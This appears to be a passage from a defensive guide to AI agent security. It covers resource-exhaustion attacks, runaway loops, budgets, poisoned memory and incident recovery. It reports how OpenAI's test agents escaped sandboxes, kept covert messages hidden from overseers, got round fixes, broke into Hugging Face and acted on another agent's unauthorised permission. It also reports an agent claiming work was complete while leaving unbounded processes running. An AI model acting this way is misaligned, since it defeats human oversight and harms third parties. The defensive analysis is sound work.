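Long runs are also expensive, because the model reads earlier tool results again at every call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input over N calls, where P is the size of the first prompt and T is the size of each tool result, both in tokens:

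total input = N × P + (N × (N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

If each call resends a 2,000-token prompt and all earlier results, at 1,000 tokens per result, five calls use 20,000 input tokens and 50 calls use 1,325,000, about 66 times as many. Provider discounts for recently processed text reduce the bill, but the total still grows much faster than the number of calls.

### Measured effects

An agent can use too much computing power just by reasoning for too long. *OTora* (2026) tested agents that shop, handle email and operate a computer, using models that included Llama-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. Its attacks increased reasoning tokens by up to ten times and slowed the agents by about the same factor, with almost no loss of accuracy. *ThinkTrap* (2026) warns that unbounded reasoning can use up shared computing capacity and degrade the service for other users.

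In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on other users directly. They ran six models on their own hardware and gave them 464 simple requests, each needing one tool. Altered tool servers led the agents through long series of calls before returning the usual answer. On one set of requests, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, and the least affected model wrote about 65 times as much as normal. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

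Ordinary requests on the same machine slowed by about half on average, and by 66% in the worst case. Excessive reasoning alone slowed them by about a fifth at most. A model's limit on the length of one reply also limits its reasoning, but the limit resets with each new tool call. The tests used older models in a simulated agent, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on business tasks, such as creating a chat channel for a team and posting a message. It found that attacks could keep agents making calls after they had finished the user's task. The last column averages the increases across five sets of business tasks.

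| Model | Normal tool calls | Calls under attack | Reached the run's limit? | Average increase on business tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 200 | Yes | 19.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 201 | Yes | 17.8 times |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 5 | 200 | Yes | 8.1 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 26 | No | 4.1 times |

The three models that reached the limit might have continued without it. Claude Sonnet 5 looks much more resistant here, but in a different test its requests rose from 29 to about 2,700, the largest increase in the study. The researchers selected the tasks and the attacks that worked, so these figures show what is possible rather than what a typical attack would achieve. Every attacked run still passed the checks on the original task, so a shop that checked only whether refunds were correct would not have noticed the attack until it was billed.

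Zhang and colleagues measured session costs in 243 runs across six model families. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, while no normal session cost more than $0.025.

### Accidental loops

Runaway work can occur without an attacker. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that were not guaranteed to stop. They confirmed 68 of the 74 cases the scanner reported, and these came from 47 projects. The most common causes were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). In a virtual assistant from NVIDIA, when the model returned an empty or malformed reply, the software added a correction to the prompt and queried the model again, with no limit on attempts.

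Most agent frameworks already offer a way to limit turns, but developers had left the limit out, disabled it or put it where it didn't cover the loop. For instance, a limit on the tool calls within each reply doesn't stop the loop if the software can request new replies forever.

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned. The true figure is higher, because the researchers found seven loops that their scanner had missed. Code alone also can't show how often these loops run out of control in use.

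Loops between agents can also be hard to recognise. *Agents of Chaos* describes an incident in which agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and took one down. It later emerged that a user had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers tried to start a loop on purpose, one agent set up two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. A limit on conversation turns would not have stopped those programs, so the operator also has to track anything an agent leaves running.

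In a hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC, a small flaw in the orchestration makes agents replan repeatedly and pass each other vague sub-tasks. Tool calls and messages increase until the system runs short of resources. Some components fail, agents invent the missing results, and other agents accept them as true. One agent then picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, which returns harmful instructions, compromises another agent and exposes private documents.

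The system became overloaded without being attacked. The overload made its outputs less reliable and made it easier for a bad tool to cause harm. Similarly, at the shop, a retrieval agent could stop responding and the orchestrator could pay refunds under a rule its model made up.

The shop should stop runaway work first and look for the cause afterwards, since the same limits apply whether the cause is an attack or a fault. An attack is more likely if the extra work comes from one customer or one supplier's tool and changes whenever staff adjust a limit. If the extra work began for many customers just after a new prompt went live, staff should first suspect the prompt.

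### Budgets for tasks and customers

Dehghantanha lists an exhausted budget among the normal reasons for an agent to stop, alongside finishing the task and refusing it, and places the software that enforces resource limits inside the trusted computing base. As with the refund limits, a line in the system prompt cannot replace this software.

The shop can base its limits on normal claims from its trial. These figures are invented:

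| Per claim | Typical | Exceeded by 1 claim in 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cost | 2p | 11p | 25p |
| Agent runs | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Time | 6 seconds | 70 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the agents working on a claim must share its budget. If each agent in the 121-run tree had its own 25p, one message could cost £30.25. Even with a shared budget, agents working at the same time could each find 10p left and together spend 30p. To prevent this, the software should reserve the expected cost before each call and return whatever the call doesn't use.

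A limit loose enough to allow normal work will miss some attacks. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of $0.10, four times the cost of their most expensive normal session, and 18 of the 69 attack sessions they priced stayed at or below it. Zhou and colleagues found that attacks tended to use as much of any fixed allowance as possible. At 25p each, 1,000 hostile messages would still cost the shop £250.

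The shop therefore also needs a daily budget for each customer, set above what its heaviest genuine users spend. A customer making one claim would never reach a limit of £1, but a hotel returning 60 kettles in separate claims would need about £1.20, so business accounts can have a higher limit. An attacker with many accounts can get around individual limits, so the shop needs a total budget too. However, an attacker who uses up the total by noon has denied service to everyone for the rest of the day. An alert at half the total gives staff time to act before it runs out.

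Budgets are most likely to interrupt long tasks, whose growing history makes every call more expensive. Zhang and colleagues tried shortening old tool results by fixed rules. Agents then completed 10 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results with one model provider, and 11 of 12 with another. When the researchers deleted the results instead, agents completed only 2 of 12 with either provider. Keeping everything in full raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%.

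The same researchers built limits on prompt size, context growth, repeated calls and total spending into the software that runs the agent. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks under each of three settings. In a separate live test, they blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 normal tasks finish. Those tasks had only four steps each, so the test is weak evidence that a normal task with 40 steps would also finish.

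Such limits seem to be uncommon. The researchers found some safeguard of this kind in 17 of 95 randomly sampled public repositories for MCP servers and connections, and only one limited cost. That count may exaggerate the problem, since they argue that the limits belong in the agent's own software, but there is evidence of gaps there too. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues attribute agents' exposure to overload to a lack of comprehensive resource controls. According to Zhang and colleagues, that study found 36 flaws that could exhaust resources, affecting 16 of 20 open-source agents.

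### Limits on depth, calls and time

The best way to set a depth limit is to look at the structure of the task. A refund needs one layer of agents below the orchestrator, so a limit of two leaves room for an unusual case. A large research task may need more layers. If the limit stops an agent from dividing its work, the agent may produce a worse answer or fill its context. In that case, it should return what it has finished and list what remains.

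A depth limit doesn't restrict how many sub-tasks an agent can create at each level. If an agent creates 50 sub-tasks and each of them creates another 50, the result is 2,550 further runs without going beyond depth two. The shop therefore also limits the total number of runs and tool calls.

A call limit can be tight for a predictable task. The limit of 200 in Yu and colleagues' test was 40 times the number of calls normally needed to create the channel. A general assistant has no normal number of calls, so a limit that suits most of its tasks will cut off a few long ones near the end, wasting the money already spent. To avoid this, the software can pause the task at the limit, save its state, and either grant more calls if there has been measurable progress, such as another confirmed order, or ask a person. The agent's own claim that it has nearly finished shouldn't be enough to get more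 calls.

Timeouts need to apply to the whole task as well as to each call. If a task has 40 seconds left, no agent should start a call that usually takes 60. When the time runs out, the orchestrator must cancel the agents below it, or they will keep working on an answer that is no longer needed.

A timeout can cut off slow but legitimate work, such as reading a long warranty document. The shop can set each tool's timeout a little above its slowest normal calls, with a longer overall limit for tasks that run in the background. If a refund payment times out, the shop can't tell whether it went through, because the company may have paid it just before the connection closed. Every attempt at the same refund should therefore carry the same transaction number, so the company can recognise a repeat and pay only once.

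Retries need their own limit, and only one layer should make them. If the payment agent retries a failed call, the orchestrator shouldn't also restart the payment agent. Delays that grow with each attempt and vary slightly at random keep hundreds of agents from retrying at the same moment.

### Detecting loops

Loop detection checks for work that repeats without making progress. The software can record each tool call, its arguments and its result, and stop the agent after, say, three identical calls with identical results. It should also detect cycles of several steps, such as the orchestrator and the account agent repeatedly requesting the same order number from each other.

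Some legitimate tasks are repetitive too. An agent waiting for a parcel to reach the warehouse may check its status 20 times and get the same answer every time. The shop can give this job to ordinary code, which checks every hour and restarts the agent only when the status changes. The agent then makes no model calls while it waits, and staff can set a strict limit on repeats elsewhere. They can choose that limit by running the detector on logs of completed claims to see which ones it would have stopped.

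An agent that rewords each call will get past a check for exact repeats. A supervisor can use broader signs of trouble, but it adds some overhead. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervising agent that corrects errors and redirects inefficient work. A filter that doesn't use a language model decides when the agent should step in. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, this cut token use by an average of 29.68% without lowering the success rate. The test measured ordinary waste, and an attacker might learn to avoid the filter.

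### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. Suppose the payment company's server normally rejects or drops 1% of calls. If 10 of the last 20 fail, the breaker opens, and the shop's software refuses further calls immediately instead of letting each one wait for a timeout. After 30 seconds, the breaker lets one harmless status check through. If that succeeds, normal calls resume gradually.

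If 1% of calls fail, independently of each other, 10 failures in 20 calls would practically never happen by chance. A threshold of two failures would open the breaker after about one in every 60 batches of 20 calls, stopping refunds unnecessarily. A service used only a few times an hour needs a longer window, because its last 20 calls may include yesterday's outage.

An open circuit breaker can stop a long task at its last step. The orchestrator should save the completed work, wait, and check the order again before paying. The shop should count only faults in the service toward opening the breaker. Otherwise, a customer could send enough invalid requests to stop everyone's refunds.

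A breaker can also respond to spending. If model costs for the whole shop reach five times their usual hourly level, the breaker can stop new claims from starting while staff look for the cause. A busy sale may also raise costs this much, so staff should compare spending with the number of orders before setting the threshold. Recovery includes deciding how to restart safely after a full shutdown.

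### Separate queues

Little's law also helps with dividing capacity between short and long requests. In the earlier example, 5% of requests took ten minutes and would have needed 300 places. If these long requests share 100 places with short ones, they soon fill nearly all of the places. The shop could reserve 75 places for short requests, which need 57 on average, and leave 25 for long ones. Long requests would still have to queue, but a customer asking about a returns deadline would get an answer.

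The shop can't always tell in advance which requests will be long, so it can start every request in the short queue. If a request takes more than 30 seconds, the shop can save its progress and move it to the long queue. Each customer should have only a few places in the long queue, so that one person can't fill it.

Reserving places for short requests can leave some empty while legitimate long tasks wait. Staff can lend spare places to long tasks and take them back when those tasks pause, keeping enough free for a normal rush. They should base the division on how often requests arrive and how long they take in the busiest hour, since a daily average hides the peaks.

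Queues in the orchestrator won't help much if long tasks and ordinary requests compete for the same graphics processors. Ordinary requests slowed down for this reason in Zhou and colleagues' work. The shop should limit how much processor memory long tasks can use, or run them on a separate copy of the model.

### Reduced service

When the limits aren't enough, the system can turn off some of its functions. ASD's ACSC recommends designing agents to keep some functions working when others fail, and to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The shop might first turn off product advice, then stop automatic refunds but keep accepting claims, and finally show customers a fixed page with the returns policy and a form. The page needs no model, so it would stay available even if every agent stopped.

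The orchestrator must not skip checks when service is reduced. If the account agent is unavailable, the orchestrator should hold a claim rather than pay it, even if the customer's story sounds plausible. Otherwise an attacker could overload the account agent to get false claims approved.

Long tasks are affected most here as well, since turning off one function can make hours of completed work useless. The shop can stop accepting new long tasks first and let existing ones continue until they can save their state. It might do this when 80% of its places have been full for a minute, and return to normal only when the figure falls below 60%, because a single threshold would make the service switch on and off every few seconds.

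Staff capacity is another limit. If the shop's two support workers can each handle 12 claims an hour, sending them 600 would leave the last customer waiting 25 hours. The form should give customers a realistic date for a reply, and staff should first deal with urgent cases, such as dangerous products.

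## Containing a breach and restoring the assets

Turning off automatic refunds prevents further losses, but a false notice remains in the index, and any notes based on it remain in memory. Staff have to find everything the false text reached before they can safely turn refunds back on.

### How damage spreads

A dependency graph shows which assets use which others. The shop can draw most of it from its register, which lists what depends on each asset.

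Suppose that on 3 November someone with a supplier's login changes a notice to say that a kettle can be refunded at any time. A customer asks how to descale that kettle. The retrieval agent reads the notice, and the orchestrator saves a note that this customer can return the kettle whenever they like. On 24 November, the customer asks for a refund on the kettle, which they bought 14 months earlier.

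```text
Supplier's notice
   |   CHECK: a second person approves changes
   v
Search index
   |   CHECK: only the returns policy can answer refund questions
   v
Retrieval agent's summary
   |
   v
Orchestrator's context
   |   CHECK: the note keeps its source and stays unverified
   v
Memory note
   |
   v
Orchestrator's context, three weeks later
   |
   v
Payment request
   |   CHECK: code compares the order date with the 30-day rule
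   v
Refund
```

The rule about refund questions would probably not stop this, because the customer asked about descaling and the shop allows notices to be used for product questions. A reviewer might overlook one changed line. The label on the note works only if the software refuses payments based on unverified notes. The date check is the most dependable, since nothing in the notice can change the order date or the approved rule.

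Correcting the notice on 20 November wouldn't have prevented the refund, because the false claim was already in memory. The notice may also have reached other customers' notes and, if the shop trains on its logs, the next model's weights. Staff can follow the arrows backwards from the refund to find the cause, then forwards from the notice to find the rest of the damage.

Damage can also spread through access, without any false text. For example, an intruder who controls the orchestrator's software can use the payment agent. In two large incidents in 2026, most of the damage spread through access.

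### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model hub, though nobody had directed them to attack it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards and went looking for answers outside their sandboxes.

The first asset to fail was an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, many workloads shared one credential for this service, and from May, agents used it to leave messages for each other. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, where they found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were already public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production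 workers, which process datasets. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company published it before knowing whose agents were responsible.

The connection between OpenAI's agents and the intrusion is well established because OpenAI's evidence matches Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's investigators found, and the same outside account appeared in both investigations. There is less independent evidence about the weeks before. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

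OpenAI says it missed several warnings. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.

Ordinary security failures, including shared credentials, leaked credentials and missed warnings, explain much of what happened, but not all of it. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw it knew about, yet by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. Missing safeguards also mattered. In a later test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

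Messages between agents also contributed to the damage. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but it went ahead after taking another agent's "GO" message as permission, which that agent had no authority to give.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance (2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Staff replaced the engineer's laptop and credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's wallets. In September, fake recruiters contacted a second engineer. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that this engineer downloaded a malicious job assignment and that the attackers then took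 control of two more devices.

On 20 October, the attackers used an internal AI tool to reach a token for deploying containers (packaged programs), according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). The article doesn't explain how they controlled the tool. They may have misled its model or just used a stolen login.

The attackers then got access to the service that signs payments from Binance's wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the next day, reported no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need one, because the signing service acted as a confused deputy and signed their transactions.

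Some of this account may change. Binance first suspected one engineer's laptop, and four days later described a campaign lasting months. Binance is still investigating, and outside security firms are to review the findings. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea, which denies it.

Ordinary failures explain most of the damage at Binance. The AI tool was one step in an attack that also used malware, stolen credentials and a signing service that accepted transactions outside the normal withdrawal process. Still, the tool evidently had access to something that led to a deployment token, and an inventory of what each tool could access might have revealed that risk.

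### Records for reconstructing an event

To explain a wrong refund, staff need to know what the orchestrator had read and which version of each asset it was using. The shop should keep these records for every tool call:

| Record | Example | What it helps staff find |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and user | Orchestrator, for customer 4821 | Whose permission the agent used |
| Prompt and model version | Revision 41; hash of the weights | Whether the fault began with a release |
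| Passages and notes read | Notice 88, version 3; note 2207 | Every refund that relied on the false notice |
| Tool definition | Hash of the approved copy | Whether the tool's description had changed |
| Arguments | Order 7316, £39 | What the agent requested |
| Result | Paid, with a transaction number | What needs correcting outside the shop |

The software around the model has to write these records, because a model's account of its own actions may be wrong. It should also save the model's output, since rerunning the model on the same context may produce a different answer.

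Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion into its systems, and finished in hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own servers. This also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. The shop could do the same with a clean copy of its own model. The log may also contain an attacker's instructions, so the agent that reads it should have no tools that can change anything.

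A full log contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, so a thief who copied it would have much of the customer database. The shop can store the text of conversations separately from the event records and encrypt each customer's text with a different key. It can then make a customer's text unreadable by destroying that customer's key, without altering the event records.

Replacing personal details with hashes does not always hide them. A four-digit order number has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone can hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash, which also requires a secret key to compute, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

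Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy the first signs of an attack. OpenAI's timeline starts on 20 April, 90 days before the alert on 19 July that led to its investigation. Binance's starts in June, at least four months before the theft. The shop could keep customers' messages for 30 days, and tool calls and passage identifiers for a year. Staff would lose older customer messages but could still trace the notice.

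Greig reports that the Binance attackers removed traces of their initial compromise. To guard against this, the log should also be kept on a separate server, where the shop's agents can add events but not read, change or delete them. The administrators who run the agents shouldn't have permission to delete them either.

### Stopping actions and revoking credentials

Suppose a staff member notices the refund on the 14-month-old kettle on 5 December. Staff should first stop payments, if a circuit breaker hasn't already done so. They should also stop any background programs the agents started, and pause memory writes and index updates so the false claim doesn't spread while they investigate.

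An order to stop works only if it reaches the system that carries out the action. When Binance suspended withdrawals, the thieves could still move assets, because they had already recorded permissions on the Ethereum blockchain that didn't depend on the withdrawal system. Binance had to devise a procedure to cancel those permissions, which took extra time. The shop has a similar problem with refunds waiting at the payment company. It needs an emergency contact there, and staff should practise cancelling queued refunds.

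Next, staff revoke credentials, starting with any that can create others. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole a signing key and used it to make administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running on a different model found leftover key material in storage and made new administrator credentials. Deleting the administrator accounts would not have prevented this while the key still worked.

If the shop's own signing key may have leaked, staff should replace it before cancelling individual tokens. They should give new credentials only to machines they have checked or rebuilt, since an intruder still on a machine could copy them. The kettle case is simpler because the supplier's login is the only credential known to be involved.

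### Preserving evidence and finding trusted versions

Before repairing anything, staff should copy the memory database, the index, the logs and any open conversations, whose context may disappear when the agents restart. They should hash each copy and store it with the logs. OpenAI connected its own investigation with the intrusion because it found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account.

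Staff then look for the last trusted version of each asset, which is the newest one from before the first harmful change. That version can date from long before anyone noticed the problem.

| Asset | Last trusted version | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's notice | 2 November snapshot | Restore it |
| Search index | None needed | Rebuild it from the restored documents |
| Agent memory | 2 November backup | Remove notes derived from the notice |
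| System prompts | Signed revision 41 | Keep it if the signature matches |
| Model weights | Last signed copy | Keep it unless its training used logs from after 2 November |
| Credentials | None | Issue new ones |

Restoring an old credential would also restore the thief's access, so no earlier version of a credential can be trusted. Memory backups may not go back far enough. If the shop kept only 30 days of them, its oldest copy on 5 December would already contain three days of possibly poisoned entries.

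Restoring the whole memory database would also delete 32 days of true notes. Removing only the bad notes is better if the software has recorded each note's source. Without those sources, staff could restore the backup and then add back only the later claims they can verify from other records.

### Why a restart can bring the fault back

Restarting an agent clears its current context but reloads the same stored data. If the false note is still in memory, the orchestrator will read it the next time the customer mentions the kettle. If staff delete the note but leave the notice in place, the next question about descaling may create another false note.

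Staff therefore make repairs in the order of the arrows in the dependency graph. They restore the notice, rebuild the index, clean the memory and only then restart the agents. If poisoned examples have already reached the weights, staff also have to retrain the model.

OpenAI's first repair failed in a similar way. Its staff rebuilt the package service on 6 July, which wiped the agents' messages, but within two days agents had created a new message board by a different method. The rebuild had left the model behind the agents unchanged. OpenAI notes that this model had been trained while the original board existed, and its analysis suggests that training had reinforced some of the behaviour.

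### Testing and returning access in stages

Staff should first rerun the failed case on a full copy of the system with payments disabled. They should then try other questions about the kettle, since poisoned memories mostly affect related requests. Finally, they should run the usual regression tests to check whether a repair has broken something else.

The shop can restore access in the order it first granted it. The payment agent might start by checking refunds while staff make the payments, then pay up to £20 without approval, and later up to £150 again. Each stage should last for a set number of claims, because a quiet week provides little evidence. A named person should approve each stage. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

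Full recovery can take much longer than stopping an attack. Binance announced on 26 November, four weeks after the theft, that it had restored withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026). A few networks were still affected.

After repairing the shop's own assets, staff still have to deal with what the agents did outside it. They have to review the refunds based on the notice, contact any customers whose data leaked, and warn the supplier that someone has misused its login.

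### Measuring unsafe actions and time to contain

The unsafe action rate is the share of test cases in which the system carries out an action it shouldn't. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 injection cases with payments disabled. The agents request a wrong refund in 40 of them, and the checks in code stop 37 of those requests. The model's unsafe request rate is 4%, but the system's unsafe action rate is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. The shop should report both, because the difference shows how much the shop depends on the checks.

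The failure rate also depends on the denominator. If those cases involved 6,000 tool calls, the rate per call would be 0.05%, which makes the same system look six times safer. Chance also has a large effect with only three failures, so the true rate per case could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.9%.

Time to contain runs from the first harmful action to when no more can occur. At Binance, the first transfer was at 20:05 UTC and staff cleared the last malicious permission at 00:10, which gives 4 hours 5 minutes. Counting from 20 October, when the attackers used the AI tool, gives nine days. An organisation should state its starting point and measure time to detect separately, so that slow detection is still visible when the response is fast.

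The two measures together give a rough estimate of losses. If a false note causes two wrong refunds an hour at £39 each, the shop loses £78 an hour. Containing the problem in 30 minutes would limit the loss to £39, while leaving it for 12 hours overnight would cost £936. The estimate assumes steady losses, which fits a bad note better than a theft, where a large sum can go at the start. Greig reports that almost $400 million left Binance in the first transactions.

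OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule would suit the shop, because a short pause would do little harm beyond annoying some customers. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company used hindsight from the incident to improve a monitor for its investigation.

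### The quality of agent security tests

Baek and colleagues examined 11 security benchmarks and 22 studies that had attacked agents and released some code, prompts or data. The studies measured success in different ways, which often makes their results hard to compare. Few tested defences against attackers who adapted, and many recorded too little about the agent's state during a run, which makes a result hard to reproduce.

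The evidence base is smaller than it appears from those numbers, because ten of the benchmarks came from studies in the same group. Baek and colleagues also caution that public code may be incomplete or fail to run. They selected only studies that had released something, so agent security research as a whole may be harder to reproduce than their sample.

Truong-Le and colleagues found that strong protection, which leaves an attack little chance of success under the tested conditions, was uncommon even among safeguards that researchers had tested directly. Their categories of safeguard include corrective measures, such as cleaning memory and removing poisoned documents, which deserve the same testing as filters. A researcher could poison an agent's memory, clean it, and measure how often the false claim still affected later tasks.

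The shop can make its own tests repeatable by saving the same records it needs for an investigation, plus a snapshot of memory and the index taken at the start of each run. It should run each case several times, because one success or failure may be chance. When a new model version arrives, staff can restore the snapshot and change only the model.
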